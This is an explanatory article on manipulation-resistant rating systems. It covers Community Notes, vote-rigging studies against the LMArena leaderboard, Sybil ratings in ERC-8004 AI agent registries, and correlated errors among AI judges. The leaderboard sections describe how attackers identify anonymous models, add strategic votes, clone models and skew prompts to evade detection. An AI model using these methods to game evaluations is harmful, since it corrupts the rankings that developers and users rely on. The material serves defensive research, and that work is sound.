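- X looks for accounts with suspiciously similar rating patterns and can drop their ratings. This makes it risky to use the same accounts on many notes.
- X recalculates each score without the most active 0.1% of raters. Notes that then score too low must collect more ratings.
- The rule that each side must supply at least four "helpful" ratings applies too, but it adds little here because the false accounts already appear to represent both sides.
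- X waits for more ratings before it confirms some notes as helpful. Once a note becomes visible, it also attracts honest raters who may vote it down.

Attacks on the full system would therefore probably succeed less often than the study suggests, especially if an attacker kept reusing accounts. But the study's simplified search may have missed attacks that need fewer resources. Outsiders can examine both possibilities because X publishes its code, notes, ratings and contributor data. Publishing these also helps attackers, and X reduces this risk only slightly by delaying the release of ratings by 48 hours. Meta and TikTok don't publish their code or data, so nobody outside those companies can repeat the tests there.

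### Agreement is different from accuracy

Community Notes measures whether people with different viewpoints find a note helpful. Notes that both sides find helpful are often accurate, because raters on either side can reject a note that is false or unfair. But an accurate note that one side dislikes gets the same pattern of ratings as a partisan comment. In the last row of the table above, the note scores 0.26 whether it is true or false.

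In the data that Selvam and colleagues used, 7.9% of notes had "Helpful" status, 4.0% had "Not Helpful", and the other 88.1% needed more ratings. Many of those probably deserved to stay hidden, but others were accurate. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) examined 1.9 million notes and reached the conclusion in their title, *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*. In Agents of Influence's *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, the builder of an AI program that writes notes about elections says that even an accurate, neutrally worded correction may not win raters' approval.

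NewsGuard, which rates news sites, found no note on 93.1% of the posts it identified as making false claims about the 2026 US midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*. This figure reflects several problems. For example, some of those posts may never have had a good note for anyone to rate.

### Using the method to judge AI outputs

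Since late 2025, AI programs have been able to submit notes to Community Notes, and human contributors rate them in the same way as notes written by people, according to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*. In May 2026 these programs wrote about half of the notes that raters found helpful, according to *Helpful Community Notes on X, by type of author*. *Community-driven API and AI writer design for openly scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes how each program must earn admission and may submit more notes if raters accept more of its work. Its developer therefore benefits when raters on both sides accept its notes, and may do better by avoiding notes that are true but divisive.

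The Community Notes method suits questions about values, such as whether a chatbot should ever recommend a drug dose. Weighting raters by their agreement with other raters can turn a 70 to 30 split into unanimous support. If 70 raters on one side say "yes" and 30 on the other say "no", the Community Notes model, with the values in the table, gives a helpfulness of 0.26, about the same as for an even split. The larger side can't win by numbers alone, and the organiser can see that the two sides disagree.

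Several of X's rules would also work on an AI evaluation site. The organiser could count a judgement towards someone's track record only if they made it before the result was public, and could keep deleted work in that record. It could also compare the votes of randomly selected people with those of people who chose the item themselves.

The scoring model is much less suitable for deciding whether the dose is correct. If pharmacists regularly rate dangerous answers as unhelpful while other raters rate them as helpful, the model may treat this as a difference in viewpoint and give the pharmacists no extra weight. An organiser would need gold items or later outcomes to discover that the pharmacists were right. The model would also need far more ratings than a panel of five can provide, because it must learn each rater's viewpoint from many past votes.

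A panel also has to decide what happens when the two sides disagree. Community Notes leaves the note hidden, but a panel deciding on a model's release has to choose between withholding a model that may be safe and releasing one that may not be. The two sides could also agree and be wrong. Politics has little bearing on whether someone notices a misplaced decimal point in a dose, so raters from both sides may miss it and give a dangerous answer a high score.

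## Open voting on AI models and open ratings of AI agents

Community Notes requires an established account and a phone number before anyone can rate a note. Two systems for rating AI have relied on weaker checks. On LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, the public votes on language models' answers, and developers use the resulting ranking in their publicity. In the ERC-8004 registries, which are public records on several blockchains, any account can rate any AI agent it doesn't control, typically for less than six cents.

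### How paired votes become a ranking

A visitor to LMArena types a prompt and votes for the better of two anonymous answers or a tie. The site reveals the models' names after the vote. It then uses a Bradley-Terry model, which gives every AI model the score that best fits all the votes so far. If two models have scores *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that the first one wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((*b* − *a*)/400)).

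A model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of the time, and one with a 5-point lead 50.7%. If two models have been compared 10,000 times and only those votes count, reversing a 100-point lead would take about 2,800 extra votes, and reversing a 5-point lead about 145. Many models near the top of the ranking are close together, so relatively few votes can change their order.

The scores also depend on one another. Beating a strong model raises a model's score more than beating a weak one, so a vote between two models can change the rank of a third.

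A vote moves a model's score in proportion to the gap between the result and the prediction, so unexpected results move it the most. If a model has a 95% chance of winning, a win raises its score by 0.05 units and a loss lowers it by 0.95, so one loss cancels 19 wins.

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) showed in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* that a few votes can change which model ranks first, even when nobody is cheating. They searched an older Chatbot Arena dataset for the votes whose removal would most change the ranking. Removing two of the 57,477 votes (0.003%) swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. In each of those votes, one of the top two models had lost to a model ranked 43rd or 45th.

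This is a worst case. Removing two votes at random would almost never change the leader, and an outsider can't delete votes from the site's records. The result mainly shows that the top two models were practically tied. Sports rankings can be fragile too. In the same study, removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games changed the top team.

MT-bench, a smaller test with 80 carefully designed questions, was much more stable. Changing its leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes by expert annotators, or 2.74%. Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that the experts and the questions may explain this stability. The experts are probably not the main reason, because the figure was still 1.67% when an AI system judged answers to the same questions. MT-bench also compares only six models.

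### How many votes an attacker needs

An attacker who wants to favour one model has to recognise its answers before voting. Huang, Nasr and colleagues did this with more than 95% accuracy for most of the 22 models they tested in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025). They then simulated attacks on a copy of the leaderboard built from about 1.7 million real votes. The simulated attacker voted only when the favoured model seemed to be present, which meant starting many conversations for each useful vote because the site chooses models at random.

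| Change in rank | Votes needed | Conversations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 3rd to 1st | 1,668 | 110,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) used the links between models' scores to make votes in any comparison help a favoured model, even when it did not appear. With 20,000 added votes, a little over 1% of the total, the model rose about ten places on average. Voting only in comparisons that included it raised it about four places. Hundreds of votes can improve a ranking, according to the abstract, but these larger gains needed thousands.

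The ten-place gain was for an attacker who always knew which models had answered. In further tests with a model that started in 92nd place, the gain fell to between four and six places when the attacker could identify the models in only half the comparisons. Adding 100,000 votes from ordinary users barely reduced the gain. A developer also benefits less from moving up ten places from 92nd than from moving from second to first.

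*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested a smaller public dataset of about 100,000 LMArena votes on 55 models. Adding up to 10,000 strategic votes could raise a model by as many as 20 places. Such votes raised 23 of the 55 models by more than ten places and moved eight into the top five. A gain of two or three places often took fewer than 2,000 votes. These results also assume that the attacker can identify the models.

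Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of votes an attacker needs to manipulate a leaderboard grows roughly in proportion to its total votes. LMArena's main text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes, so by that estimate, an attack that takes 2,000 votes in their dataset would take about 100,000 there. LMArena's specialised rankings, such as those for code and search, have about as many votes as that dataset and are therefore easier to manipulate.

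The study also found two kinds of manipulation that don't require false votes. Adding up to ten copies of another model raised a favoured model by as many as 15 places, though one to seven was more typical. The copies are in effect Sybil identities among the models under evaluation, so checking voters would not stop them. Changing the mix of prompts, for example by adding many in one language, also raised models by up to 15 places, and this can happen even if every voter is a distinct person who votes honestly. Combining the two methods raised one model by 45 places.

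All three studies tested manipulation on copies of the data, not on the real leaderboard. They show that it could work, but not that anyone has done it.

### Defences for the leaderboard

Huang, Nasr and colleagues divide an attacker's cost into three parts: building a tool to recognise the model, obtaining accounts and casting votes. They estimate that the tool would cost $440. Without defences, the attacker would need only one account and pay almost nothing else.

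Login requirements and rate limits protect the ranking only if accounts are expensive, because an attacker can get around the limits by buying more accounts. Suppose the site allows 100 conversations per account, and raising the second-placed model to first would take 450 accounts. Those accounts would cost $45 if each required a ten-cent phone check, but $90,000 if each required a personhood credential that cost $200 to rent.

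Both defences also affect honest voters. People may ask different questions once they have to identify themselves, which would change what the ranking measures. Huang, Nasr and colleagues suggest basing the rate limit on ordinary use, perhaps the median. A limit at the median would restrict about half of honest users.

Rejecting repeated prompts could make an attack more expensive, because a recognition tool trained on one prompt might fail on another. Huang, Nasr and colleagues put this cost at about $2.20 per prompt, or $99,000 for 45,000 conversations. But Min and colleagues found that their tool still worked on prompts it had not seen in training, so the cost could be much lower. A developer may also be able to recognise its own model without such a tool.

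Anomaly detection compares each account's votes with those of ordinary users. Huang, Nasr and colleagues tested a version that flags an account if an honest voter would have less than a 1% chance of producing such an unusual record. This would wrongly flag about one honest account in a hundred, and probably more among experts with unusual preferences. The test caught attackers who voted at random on other models, but not those who followed the public ranking. Publishing a slightly altered ranking made these imitators easier to catch but gave readers less accurate results. Min and colleagues found that an attacker who mixed in some ordinary votes could reduce the detection rate to 20% and keep more than 85% of the gain in rank.

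The site could instead discard surprising votes, whichever account they come from. Min and colleagues tried ignoring every vote against a model that had more than a 70% chance of winning, but the attack still raised the favoured model by six or seven places. The filter would also discard many honest votes and make it harder for an underrated model to rise.

Fleisig and colleagues propose changing how the site combines votes. They explain that a Bradley-Terry ranking behaves like a Borda count, in which voters rank all the candidates and each candidate gets a point for every candidate ranked below them. Kiribati has used this method, and researchers documented strategic voting and the nomination of extra candidates there. In Nauru, where a first choice gets one point, a second choice half a point and a third choice a third of a point, the same tactics seem to have been much less effective.

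With a similar weighting for AI models, the largest gain from copied models fell from 15 places to eight. The average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81, so the weighting limits extreme gains but not small ones. It also changes the ranking when nobody is cheating, and the researchers have not yet tested it against strategic voting. For skewed prompts, they suggest grouping prompts by language or subject and weighting each group equally. The site would have to choose the right groups, because an attacker can concentrate on a subject within one of them.

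In January 2025, LMArena had bot protection, rate limits and software to detect malicious users, and it excluded votes on answers that named the model. Huang, Nasr and colleagues, who worked with its developers, reported that it was adding login and a CAPTCHA. LMArena told them it knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking, but this is limited reassurance because some simulated attackers escaped detection. Fleisig and colleagues knew of no leaderboard that protected itself against copied models or skewed prompts. They also mention a separate dispute in which other researchers argued that private testing before release favours some developers, and LMArena published a response.

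An organiser can reduce the incentive to cheat by reporting close models as tied. LMArena has published rankings that account for statistical uncertainty, but Huang, Shen and colleagues found that removing a few votes could sometimes change the leader's status in those rankings too.

### A public register of AI agents

LMArena compares well-known models under controlled conditions, but an AI agent choosing another agent to hire may have only feedback from strangers to go on. ERC-8004 is a standard for recording such feedback publicly on a blockchain. It went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026, and on BNB Smart Chain and Base a few days later.

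The standard has three registries. The Identity Registry gives each agent a permanent number and a link to a file that describes its services. Clients use the Reputation Registry to leave a numerical rating with up to two labels, such as "quality" or "uptime". They can withdraw a rating but can't erase it. The Validation Registry is for independent checks of an agent's work and is the closest of the three to the re-checks in Gujarat. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined records up to 13 May 2026 and found that this registry was not yet running on any of these blockchains.

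Each identity is also a token that its owner can sell or give away. A transfer clears the agent's payment address but keeps its ratings, so a newcomer can buy a good reputation that someone else earned. Owners can also escape a bad record by whitewashing, or change the software behind an agent without selling its identity.

Some transfers are routine. For example, an account linked to the platform Nookplot registered 6,975 identities and passed 6,909 of them to different addresses. Transfers are public, so a cautious client could ignore ratings from before the latest transfer. But an owner could get around this by selling the account that holds the token, because the registry would then show no transfer.

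Most of the registered agents probably do nothing. Xiong and colleagues counted the agents that had both a valid description file and at least one declared service. They did not establish that the services worked, so the number of working agents may be lower than their count. One description, "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent with on-chain reputation", covered 49,187 agents.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
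|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with ratings | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Accounts that left ratings | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Median cost of leaving one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Rating accounts flagged as Sybil | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged accounts | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
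| Rated agents with no ratings left after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

On Base, 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents had no link to a description file at the end of the study. It is hard to see how so many clients could have found and used these agents.

### How certain the Sybil figures are

A new blockchain account needs a little money to pay transaction fees, and the blockchain records which account sent it. Xiong and colleagues traced each rating account back to its first source of money and flagged accounts that shared a source. They followed these links through several accounts and across all three blockchains.

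A shared source of money suggests a common owner but doesn't prove one. An exchange may send money to many unrelated customers from one account, and a platform may pay the first fees for all its users. The study gives no false-positive rate, so its percentages estimate how many accounts are linked, not how many are fraudulent.

The behaviour of the largest groups makes coordination more plausible. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 accounts with the same original funder left 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of all ratings on that chain, and 73% of those ratings were a score of 70. This is stronger evidence than the 59.2% figure for accounts, which represents only about 45 of 76 accounts.

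The method can also miss coordinated accounts because it doesn't count smart contracts (programs on the blockchain) as shared funders. On Base, one operator used a contract to fund 80 accounts. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the accounts did nothing afterwards.

Among agents that also had unflagged ratings, removing the flagged ones lowered scores by a median of 11 points on Ethereum but raised them by a median of 9.1 on BNB Smart Chain. The flagged ratings therefore did not always favor the agents, and some operators may have been filling the registry automatically rather than promoting particular agents. Xiong and colleagues did not establish that the ratings had caused any client to lose money.

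### Why a lasting identifier is not enough

Suppose the outsider who tried to overturn the five-member panel registers an agent on Base that checks drug doses. The registry prevents the agent's owner and authorised operators from rating it, but identifies them only by their accounts, so the outsider opens 30 more accounts and gives the agent 100 from each. This takes about eight cents in total, plus the small amounts needed to fund the accounts. Ana, the toxicologist, then uses the agent, finds a dangerous error and gives it 10, which leaves its average at 97.

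The log is accurate, but it can't show that the 30 accounts belong to one person or that none of them used the agent.

If the registry enforced uniqueness, the outsider could leave at most one rating, and the average would be 55. If it also applied the ban on self-rating to people instead of accounts, only Ana's rating would count. Requiring proof of payment but not uniqueness would help less, because the outsider could pay the agent from all 30 accounts and receive the money back.

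On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of the real ratings had neither a payment record nor a link to a task. Only 6.2% of the accounts that left ratings on Base had ever made the kind of payment x402 uses. The others may have used free services or paid in another way, but the registry contains no evidence that they were customers.

Even the payment records that raters supplied prove little. On Base, 669 ratings included the reference number of a real payment, but the registry didn't check whether the rater had made the payment or the agent had received it. Accounts that claimed a payment with their ratings were as likely to be flagged as accounts that didn't.

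The registry also lets a single rating outweigh many others, because scores can be almost any size. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings that averaged 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero. The standard's designers warn against using an unfiltered average and expect outside services to select trustworthy raters. Those services would still have to work out which accounts belong to the same person.

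### What the researchers recommend

Xiong and colleagues made six recommendations for the next revision of the standard, but they have not built or tested the full set. They sent their findings to the Ethereum team that proposed the standard.

The first proposal is a standard test of whether an identity belongs to a working agent. Identities that fail would receive no reputation. This would remove the ratings of thousands of empty entries. However, anyone can copy a description file, and a working service may still give bad answers.

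Their second recommendation is to define a unit and a permitted range for each label. On Ethereum, some people used the label "review" for scores out of 5 and others for scores out of 100, so an average of the two is meaningless. Fixed ranges would make ratings comparable and block a score of −155,000, but they would not prevent dishonest ratings within the range.

The researchers would also replace the plain average with a median or a similar measure and limit how much each rater can contribute. One account on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times. A median is hard to move when an agent has many honest ratings, but rated agents on Ethereum have only two ratings on average, so three false ones would usually be enough to control the median.

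Another proposal is to require evidence of a real interaction, such as a completed payment or a confirmed task. If that is impractical at first, the registry should at least count ratings with and without evidence separately. A payment check is useful only if it confirms that the rater paid the agent before rating it. The present payment system often can't confirm this, because several agents may share one payment address and some payments go through a common account that doesn't record the intended agent. The requirement would also exclude clients of free services, and it would not show that paying clients could judge the work. Most people who buy a drug-dose check, for example, can't tell whether the dose is right.

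The fifth recommendation is to make more influential ratings more expensive. Raters could leave a deposit that they lose if someone successfully disputes the rating, or the registry could give more weight to clients who have paid more. On Base, the median agent with traceable payments had received only $0.70, so even a small deposit could exceed what most manipulation is worth. But honest clients gain little from leaving a rating and may not bother if they have to risk money. Deposits also require someone to decide disputes.

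Finally, Xiong and colleagues want the registry to limit the influence of each principal instead of each account. It could group accounts by funder or ask raters for proof of identity. It should also stop accounts from rating an agent if they share a funder with its owner. Grouping by funder needs no identity documents, but it could combine unrelated customers of one exchange, and an attacker who knows the rule can fund accounts from different sources. Proof of identity would be harder to evade, but it would require a trusted issuer.

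## When the evaluators are AI systems

Limiting the influence of each principal would stop the outsider from rating one agent through 30 accounts. But if 30 separate owners each used the same language model as an evaluator, all would pass the check, and their ratings might reflect little more than one opinion. A model can run as thousands of copies at once, its developer can replace it overnight, and its user can change how it judges by rewriting a paragraph of instructions. The organiser therefore has to decide what counts as one AI evaluator before scoring any.

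### What counts as one evaluator

The smallest unit is the instance, which *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines by a user and a context window, the text the model is working from. An instance is therefore roughly one chat session, though even asking for a new answer to the same question creates a new instance. If the organiser counted instances, anyone could have as many votes as they could pay for. Few instances would last long enough to earn a record, and users could whitewash a bad record without penalty by ending the session.

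A model version can build a long record in an afternoon, but the record applies only to that version. Suppose an AI judge gets 930 of 1,000 gold items right, and the developer then replaces it with a version that is right 70% of the time. After another 100 items, the beta formula scores the combined record at 0.91 and the new version's own record at 0.70. The organiser could instead start a new record and count the old one as only ten judgements, 9.3 of them right. The score after those 100 items would be 0.72.

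Changing a judge's prompt can have the same effect as updating the model, because a judge told to look up every dose may do much better than one without that instruction. The track record should therefore belong to a configuration, meaning a model version together with its instructions, tools and settings.

| Unit | What happens to the track record | What the unit is useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | It ends with the session | Tracing one bad judgement |
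| Configuration | It is long and precise until something changes | Estimating accuracy |
| Developer | It mixes strong and weak models | Finding conflicts of interest and some shared mistakes |
| Principal | It mixes every agent the principal has run | Uniqueness, caps and penalties |

The organiser can log all four with each judgement and use each for its own purpose.

### Identifiers and owners

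The log is reliable only if the organiser can check what an agent claims to be. Chan and colleagues (2024) suggest an ID that combines a unique string for the instance with other information, such as documentation, certificates and past incidents. An investigator could look up incidents by instance, user or system version. The ID could also link an instance to others it has created. If an AI judge launched 20 helpers and each of them voted, these links would let the organiser count their votes as one.

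An attacker might alter an ID in transit, forge one in the issuer's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different instance. Encrypted connections and digital signatures protect against the first two attacks. The issuer can prevent the third only by tying the ID to the instance's output.

An AI evaluator's behaviour cannot replace an identifier. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for agents, notes that an agent may act differently each time it gets the same prompt. Attackers in the LMArena studies could often tell which model had written an answer, but knowing the model would not reveal which of its many users was running it.

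Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, describe how to connect an agent to its principal. Someone verifies a person's or company's identity and then links it to the agent or its actions, much as a number plate links a car to its driver. The name can stay private unless a court needs it, or the link can reveal only that some real person is responsible. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) argues that holding a principal responsible is the only workable approach for now, because AI systems have no legal status and the law attributes an agent's actions to its principal.

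*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends giving agents credentials that expire and that they can't transfer. It also recommends that whoever deploys an agent renew its attestation when the agent or its underlying model changes. An organiser could start a new track record at this renewal.

Who can enforce such rules depends on who governs the agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes agents under one organisation, agents that several organisations run under agreed rules, and agents in open environments with no central authority. A developer can label its own AI judges, and a group of auditing firms can require labelling in their contract. On an open agent registry, there may be no one who can require labelling. The framework lists agent identity standards among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies still have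 to fill.

### Different owners, same mistake

Suppose five hospitals each run an AI judge on the panel, and each judge is right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. If all five judges use one model and always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time, and its wrong verdicts are unanimous. The panel has uniqueness in both cases, so uniqueness doesn't ensure that the judges' mistakes are independent.

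Real models fall between these extremes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Across 71 models on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, the pair chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same developer or with the same basic design agreed more often, but so did accurate models that shared neither.

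Models can also closely resemble each other even when they carry different developers' names. A model from Google and one from another company, Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

Accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA:

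(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two judges that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions should agree on 82% if their mistakes are independent. If they agree on 91% instead, CAPA is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. For questions with more options, CAPA also distinguishes between different wrong answers and accounts for each model's confidence. Goel and colleagues calculated it for 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

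Judges can also share mistakes with the model they are judging. In one of Goel and colleagues' examples, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% to 41%). All nine judges in the study favoured models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. Kim and colleagues explain that a judge accepts a wrong answer if the judge would have made the same mistake. Barring judges from rating their own developer's models therefore removes only part of the bias.

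These two studies used older models, but newer ones show the same pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. Each picked the better answer 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as three Gemini models did. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but that answer often lost the vote.

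Weighting the judges by accuracy does little to solve this, because log-odds weights assume that judges err independently. Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time on the main dataset, 22 percentage points above the real panel. Accuracy weights and the Dawid-Skene method closed at most 11% of such gaps, even with access to the correct answers. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while independent judges who all agreed would almost never have been wrong.

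A panel can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check product labels for online shops. Together they were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, but they outperformed each individual judge. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a judge from a new family helped more than adding one with a new prompt.

### A discount for shared errors

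Statisticians have long used a formula for this problem in surveys. If *m* reports are equally reliable and the errors of every pair have correlation *r*, each report counts as

1 / [1 + *r*(*m* − 1)]

of an independent one. The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging *m* independent reports divides the variance of one report by *m*. With correlated errors, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + *r*(*m* − 1), so the reports are worth only *m* / [1 + *r*(*m* − 1)] independent ones.

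With *r* at 0.7, ten reports are worth 10/7.3, or about 1.4. As *m* grows, the total approaches 1/*r* but never exceeds it.

| Correlation | 3 reports | 10 reports | 100 reports | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.25 | 1.37 | 1.42 | 1.43 |

*RoPoLL* (2026) measured average correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 among 13 AI judges, depending on the dataset, which puts the limit between 2.0 and 1.4 independent judges. The highest correlation came from a dataset in which GPT-4, instead of people, supplied the reference ratings.

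The discount would also weaken the twelve false accounts that could overturn a unanimous panel under the logarithmic weights. With *r* at 0.7, it would reduce their total weight from 4.87 to 0.56. The 0.56 figure is only a rough guide, because the formula is exact for numerical estimates with normally distributed errors and equal correlations, not for yes-or-no verdicts.

The organiser also has to measure *r* on gold items, and the result can be imprecise. For the three leading models in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the 95% interval for *r* was 0.42 to 0.68, so the three were equivalent to between 1.3 and 1.6 independent judges. A new model version could also change *r*.

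A more independent panel can be less accurate. In the same study, six leading models were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges. Adding five weaker models raised this to 3.8, because the two groups shared few errors, and the majority vote's accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. But a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok, equivalent to 1.4 independent judges, was right 93.3% of the time. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel did best, with 71.3% compared with 68.0% for those three. An organiser should therefore compare whole panels on gold items before choosing one.

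### Separate reports from one source

Judges that use different models can still repeat one mistake if they all read the same document. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, calls a report an epistemic Sybil if it adds no information to the reports the organiser already has. In symbols,

*I*(Θ; *Z* | *R*) = 0,

where Θ is the truth, *R* is the existing set of reports and *Z* is the new one. *I* measures how much *Z* would reduce the uncertainty about Θ for someone who already knows *R*. The definition ignores who wrote the report and how it is worded, so an honest summary of an earlier report can be an epistemic Sybil.

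Bara proves that nobody can reliably detect such reports from their content alone. Suppose two reports both find a violation, each evaluator is right 70% of the time, and violations are as common as harmless answers. If the second report copies the first, the probability of a violation is 70%. If the reports are independent, it is

0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 84.5%.

The organiser sees the same two reports in both cases, so a rule that uses only their content has to give the same probability in both. The best compromise, about 77%, is wrong by seven points in each case.

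Counting all reports from one source as a single report would be a mistake too, because a second reader may notice something the first missed. If the source itself has error variance σ² and each reading adds independent error with variance ν², the average of *m* readings has variance

σ² + ν²/*m*.

Adding readers reduces the second term but not the first. If the readers share a model, they will also share some reading errors, which averaging can't remove either.

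To test these predictions, Bara had a small language model read memos about fictional companies and estimate total revenue from three figures. One rule combined the model's reports as if they were independent and produced intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time. With one report per company, the intervals contained it 94.0% of the time. With 32 reports on the same memo, that rate fell to 26.3%, because the intervals shrank much faster than the estimates improved. With 16 reports on 16 different memos about a company, it was 92.7%.

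A rule that accounted for which reports shared a memo kept coverage at 85% or above. Its intervals were still somewhat too narrow because the model tended to misread a memo the same way each time, with a correlation of about 0.72 between its reading errors. Correcting for this raised coverage to between 94.0% and 95.3%, but Bara tried the correction only after seeing the simpler rule fall short. Under the discount formula with the study's estimates, 32 reports on one memo count as about 1.2 independent reports.

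The study is a single-author preprint based on one small model and one type of synthetic document, and the model often got the arithmetic wrong. The drop to 26.3% therefore does not predict how badly a real panel would do. The general effect is much better established because it follows mathematically whenever an organiser counts dependent reports as independent.

### Near-duplicates and records of sources

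An organiser can try to limit the influence of copied reports by making similar reports share their weight. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2026) sets out requirements for such weights, mainly for combining overlapping tests of AI models. Near-identical items must get nearly equal weights, and adding a copy must not noticeably change the weights of items far from it. Suppose three equally dissimilar reports each have a third of the weight, and two near-copies of one of them are added. That report and its copies then get about a ninth each, and the other two reports keep about a third each.

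The user has to supply the measure of similarity, and comparing the wording of reports can be a poor one. A single source can produce five reports in different words, and together they would keep too much weight. Two toxicologists who test a dose independently may write almost the same sentence and lose weight they deserve.

Bara tested a related method that grouped reports by the similarity of their explanations. He replaced the explanations with text in one of two styles and left the estimates unchanged. Varying the style changed the average number of groups by 1.4, while increasing the true number of memos from one to four changed it by 0.04, which could have been chance. At every similarity cutoff, the method either merged pairs of reports from different memos or separated pairs from the same memo in about 85% of cases or more. Bara chose the styles to mislead the method, so ordinary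 reports would probably cause fewer errors.

The alternative is to record each report's sources, including the documents the evaluator read, the model it used and any earlier reports it saw. Such a record can link two reports that share a source but no wording, and it doesn't penalise independent evaluators who happen to write alike. But the organiser still has to use gold items to estimate how strongly the reports depend on each other. The record can also miss connections, because two judges may read different documents and still repeat an error that both models learned in training.

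Evaluators may also lie about their sources, particularly if independent reports get more weight. Others may have good reasons to keep a source confidential. Bara suggests that cryptography could let evaluators prove that their sources don't overlap while keeping those sources secret, but leaves the design to future work.

The organiser of a panel of AI judges can group reports by model and recorded source, then apply the discount within each group. The organiser can treat similar wording only as a reason to investigate. With *r* at 0.7, five AI judges count as 1.32 independent ones, and ten more would raise that only to 1.39. A pharmacist who checks the dose in a reference book that none of the judges has read could add far more than those ten.
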